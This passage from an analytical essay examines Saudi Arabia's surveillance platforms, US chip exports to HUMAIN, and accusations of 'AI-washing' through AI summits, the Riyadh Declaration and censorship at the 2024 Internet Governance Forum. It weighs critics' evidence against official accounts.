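Courts tried other protesters under the counter-terrorism law. By November 2024 ALQST had counted at least 15 people with prison sentences of 15 to 50 years and five with death sentences. It had reported three death sentences in 2022, and UN human rights experts expressed alarm about those three men in 2023. According to Dezeen, the Saudi government replied by denying any abuses and saying the three were terrorists with links to Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

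The evidence for the evictions is strong because the BBC published before-and-after images of the demolished village of Sharma. Outsiders have much less evidence by which to judge the terrorism charges. None of this required AI, but it is relevant to the argument about The Line because the authorities imprisoned people for opposing the same project that residents would have been asked to trust.

### Monitoring systems in use

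The state already runs identity and service platforms that cover most of the population. The clearest example of their use to control people's movements is Absher, the government services portal. Saudi women once needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad. Through Absher, a guardian could grant or withdraw that permission from his phone and receive a text message when the woman used her passport. The law imposed the restriction, and Absher made it easy to enforce without AI. Since August 2019, women over 21 have not needed a guardian's consent to travel.

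SDAIA launched another app, Tawakkalna, in 2020 to issue movement permits during Covid curfews. The government later required people to show their health status on it before entering shops and offices, and it has since become a general services app. The Nafath login works across many services. Systems like these can create detailed records of daily life. Critics fear that security agencies search these records to find or follow dissidents, which the data law would allow, but so far this is an inference from what the platforms could do.

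Baseer, a platform that SDAIA runs with the Ministry of Interior, analyses camera images to monitor crowds during the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. It has a clear safety purpose, since a crush near Mecca in 2015 killed more than 700 pilgrims by the official count. Operators can count a crowd without identifying anyone, but the privacy risk would rise sharply if they matched faces to identity records, so it matters which databases Baseer connects to.

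Riyadh Municipality has installed more than 1,600 AI cameras in parks and squares, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf*. The municipality says the system recognises offences such as lighting fires, damaging plants and spraying graffiti, alerts supervisors and connects to central control rooms. The Arab Center objects that the state alone decides what counts as "responsible public behavior". The listed offences break ordinary park rules, but officials could add others without asking anyone.

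These cameras record everyone who enters a park, so they are a form of mass surveillance even if officials never misuse them. Many cities in democracies have similar cameras. The charge that Saudi officials use theirs against critics needs separate evidence, and neither the Arab Center nor the Wilson Center presents a documented case. The Wilson Center's example comes from Iran, where the authorities allegedly used city cameras and AI to identify women who had not covered their hair, so it doesn't show how Riyadh uses its system. If that account is right, though, a government can fairly easily use ordinary street cameras for political purposes, which is a reason to watch Riyadh's system closely.

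### The argument about AI chips

Some critics extend the argument to American technology companies, whose chips HUMAIN needs. In October 2026 HUMAIN expanded its agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia by 84 megawatts of computing capacity, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). An unnamed American customer will get 50 of those megawatts.

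The concern is that computing power removes a practical limit on surveillance. A state can intercept more calls and store more posts than its officers could review. With enough chips, it could use language models to transcribe the calls, sort the posts by political content and link them to identity records. Arabic models would make this easier because they process dialect better.

Yet the chips may add less than this suggests. Training a large language model takes thousands of advanced chips, but matching faces from a camera network takes far fewer and can be done on much older hardware. Cameras in Riyadh would keep working if a sale to HUMAIN were stopped. The chips would matter most for analysing speech and text on a national scale.

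Exports of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia need a US licence. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales to HUMAIN of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent, on condition that the company met strict security and reporting requirements. American officials have worried mainly that China might obtain the chips or gain remote access to them. The department added human rights to the factors in its licensing decisions in 2020, but its announcement of the HUMAIN approval did not mention a ban on using the chips to monitor people after the sale.

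No public evidence shows that Saudi agencies have used HUMAIN's American chips for surveillance, but misuse would be hard to detect. The United States imposed sanctions after Iran used surveillance technology from the Chinese company Tiandy, according to the Wilson Center. Investigators can find a maker's name on a camera or video recorder, but a data centre rents the same chips to many customers, and an outsider cannot tell from the building whether a hospital or an intelligence agency is using them. Only the operator's records would show that. The reporting conditions on HUMAIN's licence would therefore reveal domestic surveillance only if they required the company to identify its government customers and what they run on the chips.

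## AI-washing: summits, ethics declarations and reputation

Outsiders can seldom see how Saudi agencies use cameras or spyware, but officials publicise their AI summits and ethics pledges as widely as they can. People disagree about why the government holds the summits and makes the pledges, and whether they change its reputation.

### What critics call it

In business, AI-washing means exaggerating how much AI a product or company uses. Inc. Arabia's *Navigating the Realities of AI Washing* cites a 2019 study by the investment firm MMC Ventures, which found that many self-described AI start-ups used almost no AI. The charge of AI-washing against Saudi Arabia does not depend on such exaggeration.

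AI-washing is closely related to sportswashing, the use of sport to improve a government's reputation. Critics have made that charge about the 2034 World Cup, which Saudi Arabia will host. Al Bawaba's *Techwashing* (2017) applied the same idea to technology in general. It defined techwashing as countries using "technological ambitions to gloss over their various human rights violations", and one of its examples was the Saudi decision to give a robot citizenship. AI-washing is a narrower form of techwashing. Unlike hosting a football tournament, an AI ethics pledge may cover the conduct that critics complain about, such as surveillance, so they can compare the pledge with what the state does.

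The main rights groups rarely use the word "AI-washing" about Saudi Arabia. Access Now, quoted in Scoop's *From Prison Sentences For Online Posts To Malicious Spyware Attacks* (2024), said the kingdom must not use the IGF to "whitewash" its record, and ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia's Hypocrisy* used the same verb. Freedom House used "sanitize", and Human Rights Watch used "image laundering". Arab Center Washington DC reports that critics accuse Gulf states of trying to "ethics-wash" mass surveillance. Several of these complaints would apply to any prestigious conference, whether or not it covered AI.

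### Purpose, effect and the economic explanation

Critics argue that a government that imprisons people for their online posts contradicts itself when it takes a public role in AI ethics, and that the role draws attention away from the prisoners. Freedom House's *Authoritarians Are Hijacking Global Tech Cooperation to Undermine Human Rights* (2024) made a claim about the government's purpose, calling its hosting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) "an attempt" to clean up its record. The *GNI Statement* (2024) from the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and civil society groups, focused more on the effect. It said the choice of Riyadh created the impression that the UN and the forum's participants were turning a blind eye to abuses.

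Internal documents or candid remarks by officials could establish that the summits and ethics declarations are meant to improve Saudi Arabia's reputation. Evidence that they do improve it would have to come from opinion surveys or from decisions by governments and investors. Critics rely mostly on the contrast between the pledges and the prison sentences, which is evidence of hypocrisy but does not establish either the purpose or the effect.

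The main rival explanation is that Saudi Arabia wants an economy that can survive without oil. DW's *Gulf states spending big on AI* (2023) described AI as central to that plan. Image alone is a poor explanation for gigawatts of data centres, which need paying customers. When Fox News asked the crown prince about sportswashing in September 2023, he said he did not care about the term and would continue if it increased the country's GDP. He was talking about sport, but the same economic reasoning would cover AI, and it does not rule out spending that also helps the country's image.

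The financial and reputational motives are compatible, because foreign companies are more willing to invest in a country with a good reputation. Still, some activities are easier to explain by one motive than the other. A data centre can earn money whatever people think of its owner, but an ethics declaration brings in no direct revenue, so reputation is more likely to be part of the reason for it.

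### The Riyadh forum and its declaration

The IGF met in Riyadh from 15 to 19 December 2024. It drew more than 9,000 participants from 170 countries, according to Context's *HRW condemns 'censorship' at UN internet forum in Riyadh*. More than 70 organisations had asked the UN secretary-general in October 2023 to move the forum elsewhere. A Saudi court sentenced the fitness instructor Manahel al-Otaibi a few months after the UN confirmed the host.

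The UN team organising the forum said it had chosen Saudi Arabia through a standard process. But the *Report on the UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024), by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said the forum has so little funding that it must sell the right to host, and that the host's money comes with conditions. If so, a rich government can buy a prominent role in internet policy without first improving its record, although Norway was next in line to host.

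The Saudi government opened the forum with a declaration on AI. Communications minister Abdullah Alswaha credited the crown prince's "support and empowerment" in a press release carried by The Manila Times (2024). Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia calls for humanitarian AI after tightening screws on rights protesters* reported that the declaration sought global consensus on ethics to protect people from AI-powered "unauthorised surveillance".

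The *Riyadh Declaration* (2024), as published by the communications ministry (MCIT), is weaker than that. It mentions unauthorised surveillance once, in a list of risks to personal data, and none of its closing principles refers to surveillance. It describes itself as aspirational and "not legally binding". Computer Weekly also reported a demand for an equal distribution of data, computing power and algorithms among nations. That demand is not in the ministry's text, so the magazine may have been describing a different version.

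The word "unauthorised" limits the promise further. Under the data law's security exceptions, a Saudi agency can collect personal data with legal authority. This would not breach the declaration, which applies more clearly to hackers and dishonest employees than to the police.

Much of the declaration is about digital identity. It calls for everyone to have a secure digital ID by 2030 and presents Absher as a benchmark for online government, without mentioning that men once used it to control women's travel. A digital ID can help people without papers open a bank account or see a doctor, but it can also make anonymity harder, which matters in a country that imprisons people for anonymous posts. The declaration discusses data protection but does not use the phrase "human rights" or mention freedom of expression. By contrast, the Internet Governance Forum's own messages from Riyadh said AI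 must uphold human rights, democratic values and the rule of law.

Duaa Dhainy, a researcher at ESOHR, told Computer Weekly that the Saudi state uses technology to keep power. She asked how it could call for transparency when it would not tell her organisation how many people were on death row. Saudi authorities declined to comment.

A UN spokeswoman said that Saudi Arabia had not sought other countries' support for the declaration at the UN, and that the secretary-general did not intend to back it. A government that wanted a global agreement on AI would normally seek such support. Its failure to do so suggests that the hosts cared more about the announcement than about an agreement, though many conference hosts publish declarations that have no practical result.

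### Censorship at the forum and the UN's replies

The most serious dispute concerned a workshop on the UN Cybercrime Convention, run by Human Rights Watch and ALQST on 18 December. The convention makes it easier for governments to obtain personal data from abroad when investigating "serious" crimes, defined as those carrying at least four years in prison. Saudi courts have imposed far longer terms for online posts.

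Lina al-Hathloul, ALQST's head of advocacy, spoke by video link because she feared arrest if she went to Riyadh. Her sister Loujain had spent three years in prison after campaigning for women's rights. The organisers put Lina al-Hathloul's name card in front of an empty chair and held a moment of silence for people detained over online speech, including Mohammed al-Ghamdi.

The next day the IGF secretariat, the UN staff who run the forum, deleted the video and transcript. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Censors Criticism of Saudi Arabia at Internet Conference* (2025), the secretariat published an edited video on 13 January without large parts of al-Hathloul's remarks. It had removed the cases of imprisoned Saudis and her criticism of the laws used against them. The workshop had also discussed Latin American countries, but the secretariat cut only the references to Saudi Arabia.

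The UN's explanation changed. On 20 December a spokesperson told Middle East Eye there might be "several reasons" why the material was missing. Two days later the secretariat cited the forum's code of conduct, under which participants should discuss issues rather than particular people, organisations or governments. It called its decision "non-appealable". It later told Computer Weekly that it managed its records by its own rules, "not on the advice of a particular host government".

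ALQST's *Online hacks and censorship taint UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024) says the secretariat confirmed there had been pressure to remove the material. This is consistent with the UN's account if officials received a complaint and then decided for themselves that the session broke the code. But the code covers criticism of any government, and the UN did not explain to Human Rights Watch how it had applied the code. That makes it hard to see the cuts as neutral enforcement.

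There is better evidence of Saudi pressure in the case of Joey Shea, the Human Rights Watch researcher who moderated the workshop. UN officials told her that the Saudi government had complained about a video on al-Ghamdi's case and asked them to revoke her badge. In its written reply, the UN did not deny this but said the secretariat does not take directives from host governments. Shea kept her badge. The account of the conversation is hers, though the UN could have contradicted it in its reply. If she is right, Saudi officials tried to remove a critic from a conference they were hosting, which is stronger evidence than anything in the declaration that they cared how the conference affected their image.

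Secretariat staff also took flyers from Amnesty International's stand. The flyers publicised the cases of al-Otaibi and of Neth Nahara, a woman jailed in Angola for criticising its president on TikTok. To ALQST, this looked like interference by the Saudi authorities. But Human Rights Watch says UN staff took the flyers, and the inclusion of the Angolan case suggests that they were enforcing a general rule. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Computer Weekly reports an explanation from the UN.

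In another session, on free expression in Africa and the Middle East, intruders broadcast pornography over the video link just after someone mentioned Jamal Khashoggi's murder. A panellist said this happened twice and forced the organisers to end the session. The UN called the interruption "momentary" and said it could not prevent such attacks in meetings open to the public online. Nobody has identified the intruders. The timing is suspicious, but pranksters also disrupt open video meetings, so the incident is weak evidence against the government.

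### Whether the critics' presence counts against the charge

Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told Middle East Eye that it was "quite historic and remarkable" for al-Hathloul to address a room in Riyadh. Some campaigners who attended said they had not been in the country for a decade. The UN organising team had argued beforehand, in a statement quoted in Eco-Business' *Cradle of freedom?*, that hosting was not an endorsement of a country's policies and brought the forum's values to places "where challenges exist". A UN spokesman later told Computer Weekly that a global consensus based on human rights required dialogue "with all countries".

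The Internet Governance Project partly agreed. It noted that the Saudi government, which had once insisted on state control of internet policy, had now hosted a forum in which companies and campaigners also take part. It thought the leadership was aligning itself with a more liberal model without completely accepting it. Freedom House instead expects authoritarian hosts to pull international rules closer to their own.

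The access was real but limited. Amnesty's Saudi campaigner, Bissan Fakih, said the UN's rules prevented her from criticising the crown prince by name. The Internet Governance Project reported that a journalist attending online was twice removed from sessions after posting about Saudi dissidents. The openness also came from the UN's rules for the forum. The government tolerated it for the forum's five days in exchange for hosting, which is not much evidence of a change in policy.

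If the forum was an attempt at image-building, it may have worked on some people and backfired with others. The deleted video, the flyers and the threat to Shea's badge gave journalists a story about Saudi censorship that they might not otherwise have written. Reporters who covered the rights dispute left with a worse impression of the host. Delegates who spent the week in sessions on broadband may have left with a better one, but nobody appears to have asked them.

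### AI summits and investment conferences

SDAIA has more control over its own conference, the GAIN summit, than over a UN forum. The third summit took place in Riyadh from 10 to 12 September 2024, with Huawei, Nvidia and Microsoft among its listed partners, according to GZERO Media's *Saudi Arabia plays host to AI world*. Alexa Parks, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, called the presence of such companies "a real victory for Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions". In her mainly commercial reading, the government wanted to become a regional leader in AI, and the companies' attendance showed that the industry took it seriously.

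This is evidence that the summit raised the kingdom's standing with technology companies, but not that they forgot about the prisoners. Nvidia and Microsoft had products to sell, and a firm can think badly of a government while wanting its business. A few months before the summit, Alat, a PIF-backed company, signed a $200 million partnership with the Chinese company Dahua Technology to supply surveillance technology for Saudi smart cities. The state was therefore openly investing in surveillance and openly promoting itself as an AI host in the same year.

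There was no GAIN summit in 2026. SDAIA moved the fourth one to 7–9 September 2027, according to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026). SDAIA said its international partners had asked for more time to discuss the programme because AI was changing quickly. The announcement did not name the partners, and nothing in it indicates a boycott over human rights.

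Riyadh instead hosted UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI from 14 to 17 September 2026, with SDAIA as a co-host. In an interview for *Saudi Arabia trains over 1m people in push for ethical AI* (Joudah, 2026), Ahmed Al-Ghamdi, who runs SDAIA's training programmes, said more than 25 ministers attended. He also said the authority had taught AI skills to more than a million Saudis and that "an important part of the training focused on ethical AI". Rights groups do not seem to have organised a campaign against the UNESCO forum on the scale of the one against the IGF.

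Saudi officials openly linked hosting the UNESCO forum to the country's image. The announcement in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum* described hosting as a reflection of "growing international confidence in Saudi Arabia's standing". The culture minister said it demonstrated the kingdom's advanced international position, according to Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia to host UNESCO AI ethics forum in 2026* (2026). The International Center for AI Research and Ethics, SDAIA's partner in the event, made the same point in Hassan's *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing* (2026). These statements show that officials value the reputation that comes with hosting, but not that they wanted it in order to cover up abuses.

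*UNESCO chief praises Saudi partnership, welcomes efforts on ethical AI* (Ajel News, 2026) reported that UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Anany, welcomed Saudi efforts on ethical AI. This is one of the few visible examples of the effect that critics describe, because the head of a UN agency publicly linked the kingdom with AI ethics. His praise may partly reflect courtesy, since agency heads usually praise their hosts.

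Critics have attacked PIF's investment conferences in stronger terms. In February 2025 the FII Institute, a foundation PIF helped set up, held a summit in Miami. Human Rights Watch, ALQST, DAWN and two other groups said the event whitewashed Saudi abuses. Shea called it "image laundering". Human Rights Watch asked to attend, but the organisers said they could not deal with the request for the time being. DAWN had also asked and had no decision when the groups published their statement.

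The groups also accused PIF of direct involvement in abuses, saying it had supplied the planes that carried Khashoggi's killers to Istanbul and had helped the crown prince seize at least 20 Saudi companies. Because these allegations concern the fund that paid for the summit, the complaint is more specific than a general objection to Saudi hospitality. But the summit was about investment, not AI, so the case better supports the wider charge of whitewashing than the charge of AI-washing. The main link to AI is PIF's ownership of HUMAIN.

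### The ethics principles and security

SDAIA published AI Ethics Principles in 2023. According to Arab Center Washington DC, the principles require AI systems to respect human rights and cultural values, and developers should not use AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance programs". The principles also generally rule out profiling individuals or communities. As written, these commitments are stronger than any in the Riyadh Declaration.

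The Arab Center objects that the principles are not legally binding and that SDAIA has no power to enforce them, so an agency that ignored them would face no penalty. It also says that Gulf ethics frameworks exempt security uses from their rules on responsible AI, though it is describing the region's frameworks as a group and does not quote a Saudi clause. If the exemption applies to SDAIA's principles, it removes most of the value of the ban, because police and intelligence agencies are the bodies most likely to run a mass surveillance programme.

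Security exemptions are common elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security, but it binds ordinary police forces, and regulators can impose penalties. Saudi Arabia has no comparable law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the government has not announced any formal process to pass one. It also reports that SDAIA's separate guideline on generative AI, which calls for transparency and human oversight, is also non-binding.

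Saudi diplomats make similar commitments abroad. In November 2026 Fares Al-Otaibi, acting head of the Saudi mission to the UN, told the Security Council that human oversight should remain a fundamental principle in the use of AI. He also called for openness about what AI systems can do and their risks (Obaid, 2026, *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*). The debate was about armed conflict, so his statement was not a promise about domestic policing.

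The Arab Center sees some use in such pledges even if the government made them for show. A state that publishes rules against mass surveillance accepts that surveillance needs a justification, and campaigners can hold it to that. They could ask SDAIA, for example, whether Riyadh's park cameras comply with its own principles, and who reviews the alerts before anyone acts on them.
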